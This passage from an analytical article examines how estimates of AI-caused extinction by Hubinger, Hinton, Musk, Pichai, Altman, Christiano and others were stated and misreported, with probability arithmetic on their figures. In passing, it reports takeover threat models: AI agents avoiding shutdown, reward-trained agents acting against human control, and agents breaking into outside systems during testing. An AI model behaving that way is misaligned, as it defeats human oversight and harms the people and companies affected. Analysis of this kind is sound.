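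Shendruk made the same mistake when she restated Hubinger's estimate as a risk by 2030. Hubinger expects the danger to come from technology that does not exist yet, so he may well think that little of his 10 percent applies to the first four years.

Other outlets made the reverse error and gave Coxon the later date. Williamson (2026) did so in the headline *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Leong (2026) did the same in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, and also called Coxon, a pretraining researcher, a safety researcher. TechSpot attributed to Coxon two remarks that match Marks's thread, one about the next few years and one about senior employees being more concerned. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that Marks said dangerous systems could "emerge" in the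 next few years, but he had written that extinction could happen in that time.

A few outlets added a condition to Hubinger's estimate. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) wrote that he saw a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone "without proper safeguards". Neither of his posts contains those words. Maxwell may have inferred them from his remark about the missing plan, but he was describing the situation at the time, and she made the number conditional on it. On her version, his overall estimate could be much lower. It would be 5 percent if proper safeguards were as likely as not and removed the risk entirely. She also dropped "more than", which turned his minimum into an exact figure, although she quoted his post correctly later in the article. Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave a warning with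 an explicit "if", which may have added to the confusion.

Axios added a different condition in a note addressed especially to members of Congress, saying that AI's creators foresee a possible catastrophe unless the United States, China and other countries change how they vet and release new models. That condition would make the three posts an argument for premarket burdens, but none of the researchers mentions reviewing or releasing models in the passages Axios quoted. Elsewhere in his thread, Coxon did suggest the temporary ban, which would restrict development as well as release.

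The Press Association weakened the claim. In its report, published as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Hubinger believes there is a greater than 10 percent chance that AI "could pose a species-ending risk". A 10 percent chance that AI will pose such a risk is a much weaker claim than a 10 percent chance that it will kill everyone. If there is a 10 percent chance that the risk arises, and AI kills everyone in one of every five cases in which it does, the chance of extinction is 2 percent. Hubinger's own grammar probably caused the change, because "it" in his second sentence refers back to "AI could kill all humans". Read very literally, he was estimating the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. That reading is strained, because his post begins by agreeing with a warning about gambling with people's lives.

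The summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said Hubinger had warned that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade. His "we" makes this reading understandable, but he gave the decade only in the sentence that begins "I personally". Attributing the claim to the company matters for regulation because a regulator could treat a developer's stated belief about its own technology as an admission, while one employee's opinion carries much less weight.

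The newsletter The State of AI observed that most headlines left out the follow-up about present models. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, said that Hubinger was "not talking about AI in a general sense". Newport thought Hubinger meant a kind of agent that companies already run, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step and then carries it out. Newport described the dangerous ones as having hacking tools, few safety checks and no human supervision for days at a time. He concluded that companies should stop developing these, and that doing so would barely reduce their revenue.

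That may be good advice, since those agents were behind the summer's break-ins, but it misreads the 10 percent. Newport's essay doesn't mention the follow-up, in which Hubinger says the danger comes from superintelligence and calls the risk from present models low. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, so he is replacing Hubinger's prediction with one he finds easier to believe.

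### The treaty letter

On September 9, Darren Jones, a former minister under Keir Starmer, wrote to Starmer's successor as British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Jones cited Hubinger's comments, according to a Sky News report on the website of the radio station Gaydio. He asked for a new multinational treaty on "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence" and wanted the subject on the agenda of the coming G7 and G20 meetings. He wrote that he was proposing "a safety first approach", not a ban on innovation.

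Jones's proposed treaty on superintelligence fits Hubinger's posts better than an objection to a current model would. Hubinger is worried about superintelligence from any developer, and the treaty would apply to every developer in the countries that signed it. Jones did not rely on Hubinger's estimate being right, however. He wrote that the debate ranged from "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" ahead of stock market listings, and continued, "Either way, governments must now step in." But if the warnings were only marketing, governments would have much less reason to negotiate a treaty on superintelligence, though they might have a reason to investigate the companies.

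In the House of Commons the same day, the opposition politician Ed Davey asked Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such models. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and added that it could also help to keep people safer. Several news reports put this exchange next to Hubinger's 10 percent. A reader could easily have concluded that the withheld model might kill everyone, although Hubinger's figure does not concern a present model.

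On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027. This is close to what Jones had asked for, though the letter may have had nothing to do with it. The AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, which is much like Hubinger's view of superintelligence but doesn't include a probability.

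### Anthropic's response

Anthropic had not issued a corporate response when The Next Web published its article on September 9. A spokesperson responded the next day in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, saying the company had always been open that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", tested its models for dangerous capabilities, and wanted AI companies to adopt "a lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models". Two days later, Amodei published his essay in favor of slowing down.

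In the words City AM quoted, the spokesperson neither repeated nor rejected the 10 percent figure. Rejecting it would have meant contradicting the head of Anthropic's alignment research, and repeating it would have been awkward while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she would plead with investors to stay away from a company with such a "value system".

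Hall also suspected that some of the messaging was "PR and marketing". That theory fits Coxon poorly, because he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, as he disclosed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hubinger stayed at the company, so that argument doesn't apply to him, but a public statement that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence would be unlikely to attract investors.

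## The 10 to 20 percent of Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk

The range of 10 to 20 percent is usually attributed to Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI, and does not run an AI company. Musk runs the company that makes the Grok models. When Musk gave the range in March 2024, he credited it to Hinton, and a year later Hinton gave it while saying that he agreed with Musk. In September 2026 Axios nonetheless listed their figures in consecutive bullet points, as if the two had reached similar views separately.

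### Hinton's versions

Hinton at first declined to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. When an interviewer asked him for a number in March 2023, he put it between "naught percent and 100 percent" and would say only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recounts that he left Google that year to speak freely about the risks, and put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 10 percent. His later statements of the risk vary a good deal.

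| Occasion | Figure | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2024 | 10–20%, but above 50% on his own impression | "Existential threat" | None |
| BBC radio, December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| CBS, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None |
| AI for Good summit, July 2025 | 20% | AI "devours all of us" | 20 years |
| BBC Newsnight, September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | 10 years, from the question |
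| The Guardian, October 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction | "Coming decades" |
| Channel 4 News, November 2026 | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates mankind | None |

A BBC radio interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." Newspapers reported this as the chance of extinction within three decades. The reply they quoted doesn't include a time frame, so the three decades may come from elsewhere in the interview or from an earlier statement.

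On CBS the figure referred to a different outcome, which TechSpot described as AI "eventually taking control away from humans". People might survive that, so the chance of extinction should be lower. Hinton may not see much difference between losing control and extinction. He told the Guardian that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

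His account of how a takeover would happen also connects the two outcomes. At the AI for Good summit, he made a version of the power-seeking argument that Amodei disputes, and added that AI agents would, for the same reason, try to avoid being switched off. People could get in the way of these aims, which makes extinction a possible result of a takeover, but not a certain one.

The summit's interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, first asked Hinton about "something catastrophic happening to humanity" and suggested a chance of about 20 percent in the next 20 years. Hinton answered, "More or less, yes," and added that such numbers were "all just gut feelings". A few sentences later, in the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), they had settled on a 20 percent chance that AI devours everyone. They had narrowed the outcome from catastrophe to extinction without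 changing the number.

### Thirty years or ten

On September 9, 2026, the day after Hubinger's post, the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton whether he too saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He said that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knew how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quoted this accurately but reported that he had endorsed a chance of over 10 percent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented the answer as support for Hubinger. It was only partial support, because someone can find 10 percent reasonable while personally believing 5 or 20. Hinton did rule out very low figures, saying that 1 percent would be silly.

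凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that Hinton said in the same interview that he used to think the window was 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps 10 or less. The article takes this to mean the time in which the catastrophe could happen. But in 2023 he told The New York Times that he once thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", so he may have been estimating when such AI would arrive rather than when it would cause a catastrophe.

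Without a time horizon, 10 to 20 percent could be the claim he made in 2024 or a much more alarming one. The constant-risk formula shows how much the two readings differ.

| Claim | Constant yearly risk | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% over 30 years | 0.35–0.74% | 3.5–7.2% | 10–20% |
| 20% over 20 years | 1.1% | 10.6% | 28% |
| 10–20% over 10 years | 1.05–2.2% | 10–20% | 27–49% |

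Reading the 30-year range as a 10-year one roughly triples the implied yearly risk. Reading the 10-year range as a 30-year one understates the chance of catastrophe over three decades, which could approach one half. Old horizons also still appear in print. In June 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave Hinton's belief as 10 to 20 percent within 30 years, although Hinton had accepted a 20-year version the summer before.

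The period Hinton's estimate covers shrank from 30 years to about 10, but the estimate barely changed. If the risk were the same every year, his estimate of the annual risk would have roughly tripled. But if the danger comes with the arrival of AI smarter than people, he could have kept the same 10 to 20 percent for that transition and expected it sooner. The second reading fits what he says about the period.

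A less flattering explanation is that the number was never precise enough to change when the time horizon did. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar complaint in September 2026, when he called the figure "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton was wrong in 2016 when he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and he told Thompson that he had been off by about a factor of three. With the same error, something he expected within ten years would take thirty.

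Hinton replied to Huang in the Guardian that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. If you heard that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, he said, you wouldn't get on. This is a reasonable defense of the warning, but it makes the number much less useful as an estimate. A figure meant to convey seriousness can justify studying a danger urgently, but it can't support a calculation in which 10 percent leads to one policy and 3 percent to another. The bus analogy also has the same flaw as Emily Chang's airplane analogy, since Hinton's figure concerns all of AI rather than a single model.

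Hinton gave no number in his most recent statement. When Kennedy asked him in November 2026 whether AI might exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that", as she reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026). He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were "not putting nearly enough effort" into learning how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI. On Newsnight he had predicted that countries would eventually cooperate, since none of them wants AI to replace people, and wondered only whether they would act in time. Both remarks suggest an all-in estimate, since he seems to think adequate effort is possible but doubts it will come soon enough.

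### Above 50 percent, or 10 to 20

The two figures in the first row of the table come from a single answer. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a question-and-answer session in June 2024 in which Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50%". He said he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was less, and that 10 to 20 percent was a plausible figure after taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

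Forecasters call the higher number an independent impression, meaning what a person concludes from the evidence and arguments alone. The lower number is an all-things-considered estimate, which also treats other people's conclusions as evidence. A person can consistently hold both. If two equally good surveyors measure a field and get different areas, neither should assume the other made the mistake.

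The simplest way to make the adjustment is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = w × own impression + (1 − w) × average of the others

Suppose Hinton's own impression is 50 percent and the people he has in mind average 5 percent, which is an invented figure. An adjusted estimate of 10 percent then means he gives his own judgment a weight of 11 percent, and an estimate of 20 percent means a weight of 33 percent. So he may be deferring heavily to colleagues who he thinks are wrong.

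Hinton didn't say how he combined the opinions, and the method matters. If one expert says 50 percent and another says 0.1 percent, the ordinary average is about 25 percent. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 999, which gives a probability of about 3 percent. A few very confident skeptics can greatly lower the geometric mean.

Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is the figure to use for what he would bet on, but someone compiling the views of many experts should use their independent impressions, because estimates adjusted toward other experts' views count some opinions twice. If four researchers' own impressions are 50, 6, 6 and 6 percent, the average is 17 percent. If the first researcher defers to the group and reports 17 instead of 50, the average falls to about 9 percent, because the three lower opinions are counted once directly and again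 through the first researcher's estimate.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the "more than 50 percent" part of Hinton's answer. It accurately labels this as his personal estimate, but readers can't tell from the page that he considers a much lower number more plausible overall. News stories that give only 10 to 20 percent leave out how dangerous the technology looks to him when he relies on his own understanding of it.

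### Musk's versions

Musk gave his figure at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2024. He saw "some chance that it [AI] will end humanity" and said he would "probably agree with Geoff Hinton" that the chance was about 10 or 20 percent. VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) reported instead that Hinton agreed with Musk, which made Hinton, the source of the number, appear to confirm it independently.

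Speaking by video link to a conference in Riyadh that October, Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent, a much looser outcome than the end of humanity. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he gave a 20 percent chance of "annihilation". That June, Axios wrote that he had put the risk of AI destroying the world "as high as 20%". In September 2026, Scribner gave Musk's p(doom) as "around 20%" without dating the statement, so the article is better evidence of which figure was circulating than of what Musk believed that month. Some published tables have extended his range to 30 percent.

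None of these versions has a time horizon or a stated condition, and all of them concern AI in general, not Grok. The low end of the range has also tended to disappear, much as it did with Amodei's 10 to 25 percent. "About 10 or 20" became "as high as 20" and then "around 20", which sounds like a central estimate.

Musk and Hinton draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate. Musk told the Abundance Summit that the likely good outweighed the bad and that developing AI was worth the risk. Hinton wants to slow that development. Their disagreement must be about something other than the probability, such as how large the benefits are or how much a delay would reduce the danger. A legislator who accepted the 10 to 20 percent estimate would still have to settle those questions before deciding what to require of developers.

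### Whether Musk's agreement adds evidence

In April 2025, Hinton told CBS that he happened to agree with Musk on a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over, though he called it "just a wild guess". A reader could trace the number from Hinton to Musk and back to Hinton without finding a calculation by either man.

A second opinion is useful to the extent that it could have differed from the first. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19, and that an expert is three times as likely to give a warning if it is dangerous as if it is not. One warning raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. A second, independent warning raises them to 9 to 19, or about 32 percent. But if the second expert would have repeated the first one's warning whether or not it was true, the repetition adds no evidence, and the reader's estimate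 should stay at about 14 percent.

Musk is somewhere between these cases. He had warned publicly about AI for about a decade before the summit, he helped found OpenAI, and he could have sided with any of the researchers who think the risk is tiny. His worry is therefore partly independent of Hinton's, and the fact that someone building the technology shares it carries some weight. But he presented the number as Hinton's and gave no reasoning of his own for it. It is fair to cite the two men as evidence that well-informed people are worried, but not as two independent estimates.

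Hinton's side of the exchange adds even less. He had given figures in this range before he mentioned Musk, and his 10 to 20 percent already accounted for the opinions of everyone he knew. If Musk's opinion was among them, averaging the two men's figures would count it twice.

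## Leaders who warn of catastrophe without giving a number

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, called the risk high in June 2025 but, unlike Hinton and Musk, did not give a percentage. The podcast host Lex Fridman had asked him for the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilization, and had put his own estimate at about 10 percent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai answers that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he is optimistic anyway. He reasons that if the danger really is high, all of humanity will at some point unite to prevent it, so the risk has a "self-modulating aspect".

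The transcript, which carries a warning that it may have errors, gives the key sentence in two versions. In the highlight at the top, Pichai is optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which sounds as if he is denying that the risk is high. Most likely he dropped one sentence halfway and started another, and meant that the risk is pretty high. He went on to express his faith that humanity would rise "to meet that moment", which it would have little need to do if the risk were low.

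Axios quoted the remark that month with an ellipsis in place of the doubtful words. It listed Pichai's answer alongside Musk's 20 percent and Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, then concluded that AI's makers see a 1 in 10, or perhaps 1 in 5, chance that it wipes out humanity. Pichai had given no number, and he was optimistic that humanity would avoid that outcome.

### A risk that corrects itself

Pichai was talking about two probabilities. The "underlying risk" is conditional on people carrying on roughly as they are, while his optimism is about the all-in estimate. A simple formula connects the two:

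chance of catastrophe = u × (1 − m × e)

Here u is the underlying risk, m is the chance that people rally in time, and e is the share of the risk that their effort removes. In Pichai's account, m rises when people think the danger is greater. The numbers below are invented, and e is 90 percent throughout.

| Underlying risk | Risk that people perceive | Chance that they rally in time | Chance of catastrophe |
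|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 40% | 40% | 90% | 8% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 33% |

In the first three rows, the underlying risk quadruples but the chance of catastrophe barely changes, which is the effect Pichai was counting on. In the last row, the underlying risk is the same as in the third, but people mistake it for 10 percent and respond accordingly.

The optimism therefore depends on people judging the size of the danger roughly correctly, and on their response becoming more effective as the danger grows. To hold the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent, the response must remove four-fifths of the risk if the underlying risk is 40 percent, and nine-tenths if it is 80 percent. Pichai thinks people can solve any problem they collectively put their minds to, but he conceded that it is "very tough to organize all of humanity". A partial effort might not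 be enough, since a single developer who carried on could still build the dangerous system. Effort also does not guarantee a solution by a particular date, and Hubinger complained that nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Pichai's forecast can also fail if people take it as a reason not to act, because his optimism assumes that they will respond to the risk. A legislator who opposed rules on AI because Pichai is optimistic would overlook that such rules could be part of that response. To judge a rule, the legislator needs to know how large the risk would be without it and how much the rule would reduce that risk, but Pichai gave neither number.

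People may rally only when someone alarms them, and Pichai has mostly left that to others. At a summit in Paris four months before the podcast, he said that the biggest risk "could be missing out", according to a review of company statements by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced technology. The review found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but Google's own leaders do not.

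The alarm might also come too late. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2023 that the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI". Climate change gets worse over decades, in public view, but Pichai himself told Fridman that AI can improve itself recursively. If so, the time between the first convincing alarm and the loss of control could be very short.

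Events in 2026 give Pichai some support. After AI agents broke into outside companies' systems that summer, doing little damage, rival executives agreed that development should slow down. But putting this into practice is harder, according to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Oreskovic (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that it was unclear whether a pact would mean a halt or a slowdown, and how anyone would monitor it. The agreement was also only in principle and among a few American executives, which falls far short of humanity rallying.

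### Sam Altman's warnings and his policies

Sam Altman began warning about AI before he led OpenAI. In 2015, when he ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, he told an Airbnb conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged the line to be at least partly a joke, but the worry behind it seems to have been real. According to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, Altman said in the same interview that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

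His positions on regulation have changed more than once since then. According to the Future of Life Institute, he spoke in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" and urged senators to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. In May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A license is normally a form of government approval, so these positions are hard to reconcile unless he was objecting in 2025 only to approval of each new model and would still have accepted licenses for developers.

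Altman gave no probability on either occasion, so nobody can tell whether he had come to think AI was less dangerous. His tone had softened, and in an essay that year he expected living through the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". But his objection to lawmakers was about the downsides of regulation, and he could have made it even if his p(doom) had not changed since 2023.

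By September 2026 he sounded alarmed again. He told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", a remark Scribner quoted. On September 11, three days after Hubinger's post, he told Fortune that a 10 percent risk of a catastrophic outcome was not acceptable. That sets an upper limit on the risk he would tolerate, but it doesn't estimate the risk, since people who put it at 1 percent or at 30 percent could both say the same. A regulator might find the limit more useful than another guess, though he didn't say whether 5 percent would be acceptable. He also told Fortune that OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without more progress on alignment and on monitoring what its models do. That is a judgment about particular technology, including models OpenAI had not yet released, and it doesn't depend on any probability of catastrophe.

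Altman explained what he feared in a series of posts on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* describes two dangers. People might lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company might use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. People could survive either outcome, so treating Altman's warnings as warnings of extinction narrows them.

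Sam Altman wrote that slowing down did not mean stopping, but that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not want to wait for one (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI had already begun writing safety cases before training runs that it expected to make a model significantly more capable. A safety case is a structured argument that something is safe enough to go ahead.

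Altman made this change because he thought the industry's older safety policies had concentrated on the release of finished models and paid too little attention to their development. If he is right, a premarket burden comes too late to prevent some of the danger, because a model can break into other companies' computers during testing, as several did that summer. The burden could still reduce the danger from customers' use of the model. Altman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

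### What "not zero" commits a speaker to

In August 2026 Fortune asked Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. "It's not zero," she said, and anything beyond that would be "just me guessing". *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) presented her answer as a warning. Published tables of p(doom) likewise list Hassabis's position as "above 0%", citing an interview from February 2024.

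Taken literally, a "not zero" chance of catastrophe could be one in a billion or 99 percent. Anyone willing to change their mind in response to evidence has to say "not zero" about nearly every possible event, because evidence multiplies the odds a person starts with, and odds of zero stay at zero however strong the evidence is.

In conversation, a "non-zero chance" usually means more than a chance above zero, since people rarely mention a risk they consider negligible, but the phrase doesn't convey how much more. Musk told senators in September 2023 that there was some chance, "above zero", that AI would kill everyone, and six months later he put it at about 10 or 20 percent. Scribner's article on the Anthropic researchers' posts opened by reporting that they acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of human extinction, although Hubinger had written more than 10 percent.

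The size of the chance matters for policy. With about eight billion people alive, a one in a million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million. Both chances are "not zero", but the first might justify some research and the second very demanding rules, so a legislator cannot use Ibrahim's answer to justify any particular burden on developers.

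Her refusal to guess is still reasonable. She was just as skeptical of Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, and a figure of 10 percent would have given Fortune's readers a false impression of how much she knew. She also drew a distinction like Pichai's, saying that if people do nothing to reduce the risk, "we're ending up exactly where we don't want to go". That conditional claim is much stronger than "not zero". She was less confident than Pichai that people would see the danger in time, because the pandemic had reminded her that people don't always see catastrophic risks coming.

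### The 2023 extinction statement

Ibrahim, Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and Hinton all signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. They agreed that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Anyone who sincerely signs this one-sentence statement must believe that AI poses some risk of extinction, that people can reduce it, and that doing so deserves worldwide attention. The statement contains no probability or date. It leaves open whether the danger comes from AI acting on its own or from people misusing it, and it doesn't mention regulation or model releases. Altman could therefore sign it in 2023 and oppose required government approval in 2025 without contradicting it.

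The signatories compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. The headline of Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, instead described them as warning of a risk of extinction "on par with" the other two. A priority depends on more than the size of a risk. A person might think that AI is much less likely than nuclear war to cause a disaster, but now deserves similar attention because governments have neglected it so badly.

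People with very different views of the risk signed the statement. Hinton's own impression is that the risk is above 50 percent, Amodei has said 10 to 25 percent for a broader outcome, and Ibrahim will say only that it isn't zero. The statement is good evidence that many informed people took extinction seriously in 2023, but it can't support any particular probability.

### How a remark becomes a table entry

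Wikipedia has a table of people's p(doom) values, which other websites copy. PrivacyTools' *P(doom)*, a version from June 2025, lists Altman's value as above 50 percent. Wikipedia's *P(doom)*, in a version from March 2026, lists it as above 0 percent. A reader comparing them might conclude that Altman became far less worried in nine months.

The source for "above 50%" is a 2016 CNN article about Musk's plan for a household robot, which quoted Altman as having said that AI will "...most likely lead to the end of the world". Somebody evidently read "most likely" as a probability above 50%, which is what the words mean. But the quotation omits Altman's mention of great companies, which supplied most of the joke. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* gives a fuller wording, in which AI will "probably, most likely, sort of" end the world, and "sort of" is hard to convert into a percentage.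 Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* argues that the remark was never a forecast. The table also identifies Altman as the head of OpenAI, although he made the remark before OpenAI existed.

The source for "above 0%" is an October 2025 interview of Altman by Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, published as MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. This entry is much less likely to be wrong than the earlier one, but only because it would be true of nearly anyone. The two entries are also compatible, since every number above 50 is above 0. The value changed because an editor replaced a ten-year-old joke with a recent interview, so the change is no evidence that Altman's opinion changed.

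Other rows have similar problems. PrivacyTools' copy puts Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, below 0.01 percent because he had called the danger less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Hassabis is listed as "above 0%", so both entries would be accurate if each man put the risk at 0.005 percent, even though the table seems to show them disagreeing. The range of 5 to 50 percent for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, comes from an online interview he gave in 2011.

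The entry for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is 50 percent in both copies. According to the note beneath it, he saw a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25 percent. The result would reach the table's 50 percent only if human-level AI were certain to arrive, or if the AI or its users were certain to turn against humanity once it did.

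## Estimates that state their conditions, and how reliable they are

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that people often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and that the answer depended on the version of the question. He published separate probabilities for several versions.

### Christiano's figures in 2023

| Outcome | Probability | What makes up the total | Horizon |
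|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that people build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later | None stated, but almost all of it within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Most humans die | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | 46% | 22% from takeover, 9% from mass death without one, 15% from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia | Within 10 years of powerful AI |

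He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labor obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half. In a takeover, the world is governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people, but these systems don't necessarily kill anyone. A journalist could have correctly reported his p(doom) as 11, 15, 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on the question, though none of these figures is strictly a probability of extinction.

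The ten-year period starts when powerful AI arrives. This suits a step risk, but anyone who wants a figure for 2035 must also estimate when that will be.

Christiano confirmed that these were all-in estimates, which took into account people doing their best to prevent a disaster. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance that human-built AI would take over at about 50 percent if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15 percent overall. The effort he expected would therefore remove about 70 percent of the risk. But he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent situation, since companies might solve much of the problem just by trying to make a good product.

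He said the numbers were rough. He might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent another without having learned anything new, and he told readers to treat them as having half a significant digit. Only the 15 percent estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

### His statement in September 2026

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee the day after Hubinger's post. The sentence that newspapers quoted from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) has two conditions. If developers build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and if they do, "most people could die".

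Semafor presented this as support for a warning of human extinction. But Christiano was discussing loss of control, which he said could lead to mass death. Axios quoted both conditions but not his numbers. In a footnote, he puts the "all-things-considered risk" at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three.

The footnote is attached to a sentence about a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities leading to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", so the outcome is clear. He was writing about the AI industry in general and gave the time horizons as calendar years, and "all-things-considered" makes it an overall estimate. Few public estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are as complete.

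His estimates for two horizons also show that he expects the yearly risk to rise. A steady 4 percent a year would give 11.5 percent over three years, but his 15 percent implies about 6 percent a year in the second and third years.

The conditional sentence and the footnote can be checked against each other. If "I expect" means 80 percent, and all of the risk comes from superintelligence without better alignment, then a 15 percent risk implies about a 19 percent chance that somebody builds such a system within three years. That is consistent with Christiano's forecast that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. He thinks full automation could produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in almost a decade, and that the result would be superintelligence.

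He has become more worried about the near term since 2023, when he gave a 15 percent chance that human-built AI would ever take over. He now gives the same probability to a very similar outcome within three years. His reasons are how quickly AI research might be automated and recent incidents in which AI agents, trained to maximize reward, acted against human control.

Christiano didn't show how he got from these reasons to 4 and 15 percent. One way to make the steps visible comes from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, who start from the ways humanity could survive. Science might hit a barrier that keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that wants to. Humanity perishes only if all four protections fail:

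P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

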